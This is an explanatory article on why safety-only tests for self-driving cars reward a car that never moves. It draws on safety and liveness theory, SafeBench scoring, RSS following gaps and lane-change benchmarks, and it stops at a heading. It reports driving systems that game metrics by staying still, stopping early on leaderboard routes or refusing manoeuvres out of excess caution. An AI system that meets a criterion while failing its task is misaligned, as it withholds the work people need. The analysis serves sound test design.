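# Why safety-only tests reward a self-driving car that does not move, and how speed, time and acceleration criteria prevent it

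## Why a car that never moves passes a safety-only test

Before a self-driving car carries passengers, its developers and the authorities test it in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. Many of these tests use a safety-only criterion, which is a pass rule based only on harm and its precursors, such as collisions, near misses and traffic violations. A car that stays parked in a legal space for the whole test has none of these, so it gets a perfect safety score even though it has not taken anyone anywhere. Behaviour that fully satisfies a criterion but fails the purpose of the task is called a degenerate solution. The usual remedy is a paired criterion, which requires the car to meet a performance requirement, such as a minimum speed or a time limit, as well as the safety requirement.

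A tester would notice a car that never moves, but a car that is merely too cautious is easier to miss. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that has to move one lane to the right and leave the highway within a certain distance while other vehicles occupy the right lane. A very cautious car keeps waiting for a longer gap and drives past the exit. It may pass the safety evaluation, but it fails on functionality, the paper's term for the ability to complete a given driving task. Most studies at the time measured only safety, usually by the accident rate or by how often a human had to take over from the software.

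### Staying still, wandering and stopping early

A car can be safe and useless in three ways, and a measure that catches one of them may miss another.

A car can fail to move by never setting off, or by stopping correctly at a stop sign and then staying there. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses two measures for the stop sign case. The "stop success rate" is the share of required stops at which the vehicle comes to a complete halt, and the "go success rate" measures whether it then proceeds promptly once it has the right of way. A car that never restarts can have a perfect stop success rate, but its go success rate will be zero.

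A car wanders without arriving when it drives well but makes no progress, where progress means distance gained along the assigned route, not the total distance driven. Examples include a car that keeps circling the same block and one that misses its highway exit and never finds its way back.

Early stopping means deliberately ending a run before the destination to avoid further penalties. For example, the car might drive the easy part of the route and halt before a difficult junction. *SimLingo* (2025), which presents a driving model tested in the CARLA simulator, points out that stopping early on long routes can raise a car's score on CARLA's public leaderboard.

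Some safety checks are even easier for a stationary car to pass, because they apply only once the car attempts something. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns rules of the UK Highway Code into conditions that a computer can check. One condition covers overtaking a parked vehicle on a road with oncoming traffic, and requires the oncoming vehicle to be far enough away when the car begins to cross the centre line. A car that waits behind the parked vehicle forever doesn't cross the line, so the check never runs and the car cannot fail it.

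Their simulation also suggests how little extra caution it takes for a car to get stuck. In the run labelled safe, the oncoming car was about 76 metres away when the overtaking began. That was enough room for a car with a "nominal" driving style but not for a "relaxed" one, which needs more. By its own standard, the relaxed car would have been right to stay where it was in all three simulated runs. Harper and colleagues therefore propose measuring missed opportunities as well. They use time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. If it stays above 2.5 seconds throughout the manoeuvre, they regard a decision not to overtake as overly conservative. They treat safety and performance as distinct properties, and achieving one does not necessarily bring the other.

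### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists had drawn this distinction decades earlier, for programs that run several processes at once. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated two kinds of statement that a correctness proof has to establish. A safety property states that something will not happen. A liveness property states that something must happen. (Lamport took the two words from Petri nets, a notation for modelling concurrent systems, according to a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.)

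Lamport's main example has a producer, which puts messages into a buffer that can hold b of them, and a consumer, which takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer is always between 0 and b. If neither process ever runs, the number stays at 0 and the property always holds, even though no message is delivered, just as a car that never moves passes a safety-only test without taking anyone anywhere.

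Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two notions exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and if the system halts, its last state simply repeats. A property is a set of runs, namely those that have it. The definitions are then:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P contains a point after which no continuation can bring the run back into P. A collision marks such a point, since no amount of good driving afterwards undoes it.
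- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that puts the whole run in P. Arrival is of this kind. However long the car has stood still, it could still set off.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car drives without a collision until it arrives" splits into the safety property "no collision happens before arrival" and the liveness property "the car arrives". A safety-only criterion tests only the first, so a parked car passes.

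A car that never moves passes a safety-only test because of how safety properties are defined. According to *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019), a run satisfies a safety property exactly when every beginning of that run, with its last state repeated forever, also satisfies it. A safe drive therefore remains safe if everything freezes at any moment, including the first, when the car is still in its parking space. So if at least one safe drive starts from that space, staying there is also safe. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Computer Things, 2020), a newsletter piece for programmers, says more bluntly that a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties.

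For cars, "all" is a little too strong, because the argument assumes that everything in the world stays still, not just the car. The traffic behind a stopped car keeps coming, and an ambulance may need the lane. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) makes this point about automated vehicles whose fallback is to halt in traffic, one of which got in the way during an emergency without colliding with anything. An unplanned stop, meaning one that neither the route nor the traffic rules call for, can cause harm that a count of the car's own collisions leaves out.

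A safety property can also forbid certain ways of being stuck. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among their examples, with deadlock as the bad thing. *CoSafe* (2026), a system that supervises several automated vehicles in mixed traffic, checks for collisions, stop-signal hazards, stalling and deadlock. It reports a deadlock when vehicles form a closed chain in which each one waits for a piece of road that the next one occupies or plans to occupy, so that none can move forward unless at least one changes its plan. Such a check helps against staying still but not against wandering, because, as Computer Things notes of software, a system whose parts spin in circles is still free of deadlock.

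### Why performance requirements take the form of deadlines

Adding "the car eventually arrives" to the pass rule would not make a stationary car fail, because no test can show that the car will never arrive. After an hour or even a week in the parking space, it might still leave in the next minute. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) summarises the classical result that a finite observation can always expose the violation of a safety property but never that of a liveness property, such as eventual arrival.

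"The car arrives within 240 seconds" is different because once 240 seconds have passed without an arrival, the tester knows that the car has failed, and nothing it does later can change that. The deadline makes the requirement behave much like a safety property. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Because time keeps passing while the car is parked, the car could satisfy the other safety rules by staying still, but it would miss the deadline.

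Deadlines are also closer to what people mean by "eventually". Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009) observe in *From liveness to promptness* that designers who write "eventually" tend to have some bound in mind without knowing its value, and that a system which meets a liveness requirement is often unacceptable if the wait has no limit. But somebody has to choose the deadline. A car that dawdles will pass if the deadline is too long, while one that is too short pushes cars towards harsh driving and fails a sensible car that was held up in traffic. The risk of harsh driving is one reason to pair a time limit with a limit on acceleration.

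### Four cars on a two-kilometre route

This example and its numbers are invented to show how the measures work. The route is 2 km long and the speed limit is 50 km/h. Besides avoiding collisions, a car has to meet three requirements.

- Its average speed ratio, which is average speed divided by a reference maximum (here the speed limit), must be at least 0.6.
- Its completion time, from the start to the destination, must be at most 240 seconds.
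- Its peak acceleration, the largest acceleration or braking, forward or sideways, at any moment of the run, must be at most 4 m/s².

Four cars take the test and none of them collides with anything.

| Car | Average speed ratio | Completion time | Peak acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | never arrives | 0 m/s² | fails speed and time |
| Circling at 40 km/h | 0.8 | never arrives | 2.5 m/s² | fails time |
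| Hard-braking | 0.96 | 150 s | 7 m/s² | fails acceleration |
| Smooth | 0.72 | 200 s | 2.5 m/s² | passes |

A test that counted only collisions would pass all four and give no reason to prefer the smooth car to the parked one.

The parked car has the lowest acceleration of the group, so an acceleration limit alone would not exclude it. The same thing happens in published benchmarks. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a car gets top marks for comfort if it gets stuck at a junction, inches along behind an obstacle or stops before the end of the route, because it hardly accelerates.

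A speed criterion alone is not enough, because a car can keep moving without getting any closer to its destination. For example, a car circling a roundabout with a radius of 50 metres at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) has a sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s², the speed squared divided by the radius, which is within the limit. In 240 seconds it covers about 2,670 metres, a third more than the length of the route, but it returns to its starting point every lap.

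Counting only the part of a car's speed that points towards its destination can expose a car that just circles a roundabout. *Simulation-based Analysis of a Novel Loop-based Road Topology for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ramdhan, Trandinh and colleagues, 2024) defines "progress rate" as the component of a vehicle's velocity in the direction of its destination, divided by the speed limit. The rate is 1 for a car heading straight for its destination at the limit, 0 for a car that is stationary or moving at right angles to that direction, and −1 for a car driving directly away at the limit. Over a full lap of the roundabout, the approach and retreat cancel, so the average is exactly zero, the same as for a parked car. On real roads, however, the measure also penalises a car that correctly follows a bend in its route. In the paper's simulations of a loop-shaped road network, vehicles drove 33% further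 than on an ordinary grid and often headed in the wrong direction for a while, yet their trips took less time. Measuring progress along the assigned route avoids this problem.

The hard-braking car completed the route quickly, given that the route takes 144 seconds at the speed limit even without allowing for starting and stopping. It fails only because it braked at 7 m/s², above the example's limit of 4 m/s². That limit is close to one in actual use. The comfort bounds that SimLingo lists allow 4.05 m/s² of braking, 2.40 m/s² of forward acceleration and 4.89 m/s² sideways. Unlike the other two requirements, the acceleration limit excludes none of the degenerate behaviours. It is meant to keep cars from meeting the deadline by driving roughly.

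A limit on peak acceleration would fail a car for braking at 7 m/s² when a child runs into the road, even though braking that hard would be right. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* raises this objection to a benchmark built from dangerous situations, which often call for a hard brake or a sharp swerve, but whose comfort bounds come from ordinary human driving. A peak limit makes sense on a route without emergencies. Elsewhere, it needs an exception for justified braking, and someone has to define what counts as justified.

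### When the time limit makes the speed requirement redundant

The time and speed requirements in the example overlap. A car that covers 2,000 metres in 240 seconds averages 8.33 m/s, or 30 km/h, which is a ratio of exactly 0.6, so any car that finishes in time also meets the speed requirement. A car that takes a detour and still finishes in time has a higher average speed because it drives further.

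A car can meet the speed requirement and still miss the time limit. For example, a car that finishes after a 3 km detour at a speed ratio of 0.7 needs about 309 seconds, which is too long. If a designer could keep only one of the two requirements on a fixed route, it should be the time limit.

A speed measure still helps in some situations. Where a test uses many routes of different lengths, one ratio can replace a long list of time limits. A test with no destination, such as an hour of ordinary city driving, has no completion time. Measuring speed over short sections also helps to detect slow driving that doesn't show up in the total time. A car could drive the first kilometre at 50 km/h in 72 seconds and the second at about 21 km/h in 168 seconds, and arrive exactly on the deadline with a line of traffic behind it.

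Some runs end before the destination for reasons unrelated to the car, such as a simulator crash. Speed up to that point is still some evidence, but it needs care, because measuring only that part of the run can also let a car that stops early pass. Suppose the smooth car had halted after 1,500 metres and 150 seconds, short of a difficult junction. If the tester computes the average up to the halt, the ratio is 0.72 and the car passes on speed. If the clock runs on to 240 seconds, the ratio falls to 0.45 and the car fails. Route completion, the share of the assigned route that the car has driven, shows the problem more directly, at 75%.

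### Combining safety and performance in one result

A parked car can do well or badly depending on how a test's designer combines the chosen measures into one result.

A car must meet every criterion to pass the four-car test, so it fails if it crashes or doesn't arrive, however well it does on the other criteria. This pass/fail scoring loses detail, because a car that arrives in 241 seconds gets the same result as one that never moves.

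A gate is a condition that a car must meet to avoid scoring zero or failing the whole test. Cars that meet it still get a graded score. If the only gate is avoiding collisions, a parked car passes it and also earns any points available for smoothness and lawful driving. If there is a gate on progress, the parked car scores zero or fails the test.

Multiplying a safety score by route completion also prevents a parked car from scoring well. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous simulated scenarios, calculates its driving score as route completion (from 0 to 100) times a penalty factor of 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction weights). Each collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, each collision with another vehicle 0.70 and each red light run 0.40. The parked car has a penalty factor of 1, the best possible, but it completes none of the route, so it scores 0. A car that finishes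 the route after hitting one other vehicle scores 100 / 1.7, or about 59.

Multiplying route completion by an infraction penalty works less well when a car covers only part of the route. A car that drives half the distance without an infraction and then stops scores 50 × 1 = 50, the same as a car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian (100 × 0.5 = 50). Scoring these runs equally is a value judgement that is built into the formula without discussion.

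The weighted sum favors a motionless car most, because a high value on one measure can make up for a low value on another. If a score is four-fifths safety and one-fifth route completion, each marked out of 100, a parked car gets 80, while a car that finishes the route with a safety mark of 70 gets 56 + 20 = 76. *ChatScene* (2024), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, combines collision rate, route completion, time, average acceleration and other measures into one overall score, using weights from an earlier benchmark, SafeBench. Whether a parked car can do well under such a score depends on the weights and on the completion time the benchmark records for a car that never arrives.

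### Counts, rates and what to divide by

A safety measure can itself favour inaction, however a designer combines it with other measures. A plain count of crashes favours inaction most strongly, because not driving is the surest way to avoid a crash. A car that has crashed once in 100,000 km scores worse on this count than a car that has never been driven.

If the test measures crashes per kilometre instead, the parked car's rate is undefined, because it has 0 crashes in 0 km. This is the right result, since there is no evidence about how the car drives. But if the evaluation software replaces the undefined value with 0, the parked car gets the best possible rate. Testers can prevent this by setting a minimum distance below which they report no rate.

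With other denominators, a car that never moves can pass. Feng and colleagues estimate the accident rate as m / n, where n is the number of scenarios of some type that the car has met and m is the number that ended in an accident. On the road, a parked car never has another vehicle cut in front of it, so for that scenario type n is 0 and the rate is undefined. In a simulator that assigns each car 100 scenarios and counts them all, the same car gets a perfect 0 / 100.

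A score measured over time can reward a car for standing still, because time accumulates whether or not the car moves. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, examined a comfort score that splits each drive into one-second pieces and reports the share that are comfortable. Every second at a standstill counted as comfortable. Across eight driving models, the score correlated almost perfectly with the time spent stationary (r = 0.97). When they corrected errors in the calculation and scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

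Measuring crashes per kilometre driven does not fully solve the problem either. The circling car covers 960 km in a day on its roundabout, and if it hits nothing, its crash rate is zero. Dividing crashes by progress along the route excludes those kilometres, but a car that stops before every difficult junction still accumulates crash-free kilometres on the easy stretches. A crash rate per completed trip gives no score to the stationary car, the circling car or the car that stops at junctions, because none of them completes a trip, but it counts a trip round the corner the same as a trip across the city.

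## Simulated scenario tests: SafeBench and an overtaking test

A simulated scenario is a short test that puts the car in one traffic situation, such as a junction or a lane change, to see what it does. Dangerous situations are rare on real roads, but a simulator can stage thousands of them. The choice of situations, as well as the scoring method, affects which cars look good.

Feng and colleagues illustrate safety testing with a cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the space ahead of the car. They describe the scenario by the distance between the vehicles at that moment and the difference in their speeds. The car only has to avoid a crash, so it can't fail by being too cautious, as it can in their highway exit example. They measure safety by the accident rate in situations like the cut-in, and functionality by the failure rate in tasks like the exit.

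The same statistical method works for both rates. Testers stage rare situations more often than they occur on the road, then give each result less weight to correct for this. For example, if dense traffic beside an exit occurs on one trip in 100 and testers stage it in half of their runs, each failure counts as 0.01 / 0.5, or one-fiftieth, of a failure. They choose situations based on how often each one occurs and how likely it is to produce the event they are counting. If that event is an accident, the test library may contain few of the exits where an overly cautious car gets stuck, so testers need to choose a separate set of scenarios to test functionality.

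### What SafeBench would give a motionless car

In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) built a test platform on the CARLA simulator using eight situations that often precede crashes, such as a vehicle running a red light across the car's path. They generated 3,140 scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four trial drivers crashed. This rule would have excluded any scenario in which all four got stuck without a collision.

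SafeBench has ten measures on three levels. The safety level covers collisions, red lights, stop signs and distance driven off the road. The etiquette level covers average acceleration, yaw velocity (how fast the car turns) and lane invasions. The functionality level has three measures:

- Route following is 1 minus the average of min(x / 5, 1), where x is the car's average distance in metres from the planned route during a run.
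- Route completion is the average share of the route that the car drives. Some versions use uncompleted route instead, which is 1 minus this share.
- Time spent is the average duration of the runs in which the car completed the whole route.

The overall score is a weighted sum of ten measures. A measure with value m and maximum value M enters the sum as m / M if a high value is good, or as 1 − m / M if a low value is good. The last column of this table applies the formula to a car that never moves and is never hit.

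| Measure | Weight | Maximum | Motionless car's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 |
| Red lights run | 0.099 | 1 | 0.099 |
| Stop signs run | 0.099 | 1 | 0.099 |
| Distance off the road | 0.099 | 50 | 0.099 |
| Route following | 0.050 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Route completion | 0.050 | 1 | 0 |
| Time spent | 0.050 | 60 | 0 or 0.050 |
| Average acceleration | 0.020 | 8 | 0.020 |
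| Yaw velocity | 0.020 | 3 | 0.020 |
| Lane invasions | 0.020 | 20 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.002 | | 0.902 or 0.952 |

The weighted sum would rank the motionless car first. The best of the eleven learned drivers that Xu and colleagues tested scored 0.679. Even in harmless versions of the scenarios, where the other vehicles drove normally, no driver scored above 0.848.

The researchers did not test a stationary car, and some of the simulated vehicles might run into one. But the car would have to be in a collision in about 45% of the scenarios for its score to fall from 0.902 to 0.679.

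Good driving scores only slightly higher than staying still. A car that finished every route in 20 seconds, exactly on course and without a violation, would score about 0.955 if it also earned half of the etiquette points. One collision in every nine scenarios would lower its score to that of the motionless car. Route completion is the only measure certain to lower a motionless car's score, and it is worth just 0.05.

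*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to generate dangerous but avoidable scenarios, notes that SafeBench's code differs from the published description and has no etiquette level. The study follows the code and uses five measures: collisions, weighted 0.4; uncompleted route, 0.3; and distance off the road, route following and time spent, 0.1 each. With these weights, a motionless car scores 60 out of 100, or 70 if the software treats its missing time as zero.

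That is a clear improvement. The two driving systems that Chen and colleagues compared scored between 90 and 94 in ordinary traffic, far above the motionless car. In the most hostile traffic, however, one of them crashed in 70% of runs and scored 57, so the motionless car would have beaten it. (The times they report are all longer than the 30-second maximum they list, so the code probably uses a different limit. This makes no difference to a car that has no time at all.)

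### Completion time needs completion rate beside it

Time spent is averaged only over completed routes, so a parked car does not necessarily fail this measure. If a car completes no routes, its average is undefined, and if the software replaces the undefined value with zero, the car gets the best possible score.

The same problem affects cars that finish only some of their routes. Suppose a test has five easy routes that take 15 seconds each and five hard ones that take 40. A car that completes all ten averages 27.5 seconds. A car that completes only the easy routes averages 15 seconds over the routes it finished, so it looks almost twice as fast. Reporting the completion rate next to the average time shows that it missed half the routes. Alternatively, testers can count every unfinished run at the time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, the car that completes only the easy routes averages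 37.5 seconds.

*SafeBench* describes a trade-off between functionality and safety, partly because the driver with the shortest average time, 16.8 seconds, also had the highest collision rate of the four in the main comparison, 83%. But the average time leaves out runs that end in a crash, so a driver that crashes in the harder scenarios may appear faster than it is.

Xu and colleagues' other example has a similar weakness. The driver that completed the most of its routes, 75% on average, also ran the most red lights and stop signs. But these violations are counted per scenario, not per light or sign, and a car that gets further along a route reaches more of both. The same driver had the lowest collision rate of the four, so there was no trade-off between completing routes and avoiding collisions.

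### The overtaking test

Testers can avoid the problems of a weighted sum by checking safety and performance separately, as Harper and colleagues suggest for overtaking a parked vehicle. At the centre line, their safety check compares the distance to the oncoming vehicle with the distance the manoeuvre needs. To calculate that second distance, they modelled pulling out, passing and cutting back in, and added room for the oncoming vehicle to stop. By their formula, a vehicle at 25 mph needs about 17 metres to stop. A relaxed driver leaves more space around the parked vehicle and steers less sharply, so the manoeuvre needs a longer distance.

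In three simulated runs, the car followed the same path at 25 mph, and only the oncoming vehicle's starting point changed. The researchers checked each run against the distance that each of three driving styles would require.

| Run | Distance to oncoming vehicle | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.43 m | fail | pass | pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | fail | fail | pass |
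| Collision | 35.63 m | fail | fail | fail |

The vehicles approached each other at a combined 50 mph, so these distances correspond to about 3.4, 2.6 and 1.6 seconds. The aggressive style needs 40 metres, or 1.8 seconds.

In the first row, the car overtook safely but fails the safety check if the tester is over-cautious and assumes a relaxed style. Harper and colleagues point out that testers who cannot see the car's plans may have to make the most cautious assumption, and will then record safe manoeuvres as violations. A developer who adjusts the car until it passes such a check will end up with a car that waits for longer gaps.

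To judge performance, they divide the possible situations into four zones:

- In zone A, the distance available is shorter than the distance needed, so overtaking is unsafe.
- Zone B is a safety margin that rules out near misses.
- In zone C, the car overtakes safely and makes good use of the gaps in traffic.
- In zone D, the time to collision stays above 2.5 seconds, so not overtaking is a missed opportunity.

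They consider the least aggressive style that reaches zone C the best choice. A car that always drives in the relaxed style will treat as unsafe some gaps it could have used by driving a little more briskly.

The researchers chose the gaps in the three runs, so the results don't show how much time a relaxed car would lose in real traffic. That depends on how often gaps of each length occur, and the researchers only assume a distribution for this. The lost time could matter commercially, because a robotaxi may need to complete a minimum number of paid trips a day.

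Harper and colleagues discuss the zones but did not run a check for missed opportunities. Such a check would have to start before the car crosses the centre line, which is when the safety check starts. It could use a type of rule they describe for highway exits, under which a car that starts indicating must enter the exit lane within a set time. For overtaking, the rule would start when a gap appears in zone D and require the car to pull out before the gap closes. A car that stayed behind the parked vehicle would fail each time it missed such a gap.

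The check should count only gaps the car could see were clear. In a video Harper and colleagues analysed, a human driver pulled out on a road that looked empty and had to abort about six seconds later, when an oncoming vehicle emerged from behind a dip and a bend. A simulator has the position of every vehicle, including hidden ones, so a check that relies on those positions could penalise a car for waiting when its view was blocked.

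### Safe lane changes and successful ones

Separate rates for safety and success can still mislead if nobody checks whether the same runs achieved both. *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) tested four methods of deciding when to change lanes on a simulated highway. MOBIL follows fixed rules, while PPO, D3QN and A2C learn by trial and error from rewards. In 422 fixed scenarios, a run counted as safe if the lane change caused no collision and as successful if the car ended up in a different lane.

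The first two columns of results below come from the benchmark. The third is calculated from the benchmark's counts for each type of scenario, and some entries are ranges because the counts don't determine an exact value.

| Method | Safe | Successful | Both | Average speed in random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBIL | 99.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 42.0 km/h |
| PPO | 99.3% | 97.2% | 96.4–97.2% | 42.2 km/h |
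| D3QN | 90.5% | 95.7% | 86.3–87.7% | 38.1 km/h |
| A2C | 85.8% | 14.0% | 0–0.9% | 28.5 km/h |

A2C's safety rate is not far below D3QN's, but it comes almost entirely from not changing lanes. In two types of scenario (357 runs in total), A2C never crashed and never left its lane. Those runs make up all but five of its 362 safe runs. In two other types, it crashed in all 55 runs, but each counted as a success because the car ended up in another lane. A2C changed lanes in four of the remaining ten runs. So at most 4 of the 422 runs (about 1%) were both safe and successful, whereas multiplying the safety and success rates would suggest about 12%.

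A separate test in random traffic shows how much staying in lane can slow a car down. A2C's safety rate was 94.4%, less than three percentage points below PPO's. But its average speed was only 48% of the 60 km/h target, compared with 70% for PPO, and it took 62 seconds to cover a stretch that PPO covered in 35. It changed lanes an average of 0.02 times per run. Wang and colleagues treat fewer lane changes as better, presumably to discourage weaving, so A2C has the best result on that measure.

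A2C also did worse on peak acceleration. In the fixed scenarios, its average peak was about four times PPO's, probably because a car that stays behind a slow vehicle eventually has to brake hard. An acceleration limit can therefore catch some overly passive driving in moving traffic, even though a parked car would stay within the limit.

### Speed towards the destination

Average speed exposes A2C, but it would not expose a car that wanders. The progress rate that Ramdhan and colleagues use would, and its formula shows why:

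progress rate = (v · d) / v_max

Here v is the car's velocity, d is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the car to its destination, and v_max is the speed limit. The product v · d is the speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is also the rate at which the straight-line distance to the destination shrinks. Over a drive of T seconds with a constant speed limit, the average is therefore:

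average progress rate = (distance at the start − distance at the end) / (v_max × T)

A detour affects the progress rate only through the time it takes. Suppose the destination is 1,000 metres away in a straight line and the limit is 50 km/h. A car that arrives in 100 seconds has an average progress rate of 0.72, and a parked car has a rate of 0. A car that drives around at 40 km/h for 100 seconds covers more than 1,100 metres, but if it ends up only 100 metres closer to the destination, its rate is 0.07.

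The simulations by Ramdhan and colleagues also show why a measure that falls when traffic stops is useful. They count a halt when a vehicle stays below 10 km/h for at least two seconds. On an ordinary street grid, the number of halts began to fall once traffic became very dense, but the roads were close to deadlock and each halt lasted longer. Average energy use also fell, since vehicles stuck in traffic covered less distance. A car that stops once and never moves again would therefore score very well on both measures.

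### Requirements that depend on each other

In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for traffic situations that make a car break several requirements at once. When the surrounding traffic is moving, a car that never moves is certain to break only two of their five requirements.

| Requirement | Measure | Car that never moves |
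|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | smallest distance to any object | passes unless something comes close |
| Leave time to react | smallest time to collision | passes unless something approaches |
| Finish within the time budget | route completion | fails, at 0% |
| Accelerate smoothly | jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | passes, at 0 |
| Keep a reasonable speed | difference from an acceptable range | fails while traffic is moving |

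The minimum acceptable speed is a fixed fraction of the average speed of the surrounding vehicles. If the fraction is one half and the traffic averages 40 km/h, a stationary car is 20 km/h too slow. In a stopped queue, the average is zero, so a stationary car meets the speed requirement. This is fair if the car is waiting its turn. But a car that causes the queue by blocking the others also passes, so the time budget is needed to catch it.

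The tested car ran InterFuser, a driving system for CARLA, on six roads. A learning program placed other vehicles around it and chose their behavior, such as changing lanes or braking hard. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the program. One combined violations of all the tested requirements into a single reward, with equal weights. The other kept a separate reward for each requirement and varied their relative importance during training.

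The version with separate rewards found more scenarios with violations, and a wider variety of them, while the version with a single reward tended to find more severe violations. This may be because the single reward is a sum, so one very large violation can make up for the absence of another. Which version did better also depended on the combination of requirements and, to a lesser extent, on the road.

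The requirements can conflict because driving slowly usually makes it easier to keep a distance and accelerate smoothly, but harder to arrive on time and keep up with traffic. A car can also fail several of them at once, since a collision ends the run before the car finishes the route. The experiment compares ways of finding such failures, so it does not measure how much smoothness or distance a car must give up to arrive on time.

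Wu and colleagues also warn that a run in which route completion stays at 0% may be an ineffective test. A car that never responds misses its time budget whatever the other vehicles do, so the learning program gets no information about which traffic causes problems. It makes sense to leave such runs out of the search, but an evaluation of the car should still count them as failures.

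## Safe-distance rules and planners that freeze

A car can also freeze when nobody is trying to raise a test score. Its safety rules may be so cautious that they leave little room to drive, or its software may find no path through the traffic that it classifies as safe.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017 Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a set of mathematical safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) first considers a stricter standard, under which an action is safe only if no accident can ever follow it. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't meet this standard, because the vehicles around it could all close in and leave it nowhere to go. The paper says that forbidding such situations "amounts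 to staying in the parking lot".

RSS asks for less. The car must never cause an accident, and it must leave room for reasonable mistakes by others. This is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the interpretation to be:

- sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the duty, and that there would be no accidents if every road user followed it;
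- useful, meaning that it leads to agile driving, because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic;
- efficiently verifiable, meaning that a developer can prove that a car follows it without tracing every distant consequence of each action.

They include usefulness because a rule can be careful and still make driving impractical. Their example is a rule that lets a car change lanes only if no other driver has to adjust. In dense traffic, a long enough gap may never appear.

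The RSS rules were designed with usefulness in mind, but none of them requires the car to make progress. The five rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on the right of way, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another. A parked car breaks none of these rules, and only the last could require it to move, for example out of the path of a vehicle about to hit it. A test that checks only whether a car follows RSS is therefore a safety-only test.

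### The safe following distance

The best-known part of RSS is a formula for the gap a car should leave to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The safe gap is the distance the rear car covers in all this, minus the distance the front car covers while stopping:

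d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

- d is the safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a_accel is the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- a_min is the least braking the rear car will apply after that.
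- a_max is the hardest braking the rule expects of the front car.

When the gap becomes shorter than d, the rear car must, after the response time, brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not set off.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. If it does, it covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

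Each assumption affects how much traffic a road can carry. The table shows the largest possible flow in one lane if every car is 5 metres long, drives at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the safe gap.

| Assumptions | Safe gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| Response time is 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m | 830 |

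Harder braking by the rear car raises the flow by almost half, but it is uncomfortable for passengers when the car has to respond, since 6 m/s² is well above the comfort bound of 4.05 m/s² that SimLingo lists. A faster response has a similar effect on flow without the harsh braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives the response time of 0.3 seconds as an example value, with the same acceleration and braking values as in the first row.

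In the last row, the most cautious case, the rear car treats every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. But an assumption that is too relaxed is dangerous, because the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than a_max, and the rear car can't know how hard that car can brake. The choice trades soundness against usefulness, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

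RSS can favour a motionless car more strongly when used as a graded score. Hasuo describes a simple safety score equal to the actual gap minus the required gap. With the values in the example, a car following 60 metres behind another at 20 m/s scores 3.5 metres. If the rear car stands still while the other drives away at 20 m/s, the required gap is zero and the score grows by 20 metres every second. Capping the score once the gap is safe would remove this advantage.

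### What the proof of optimality covers

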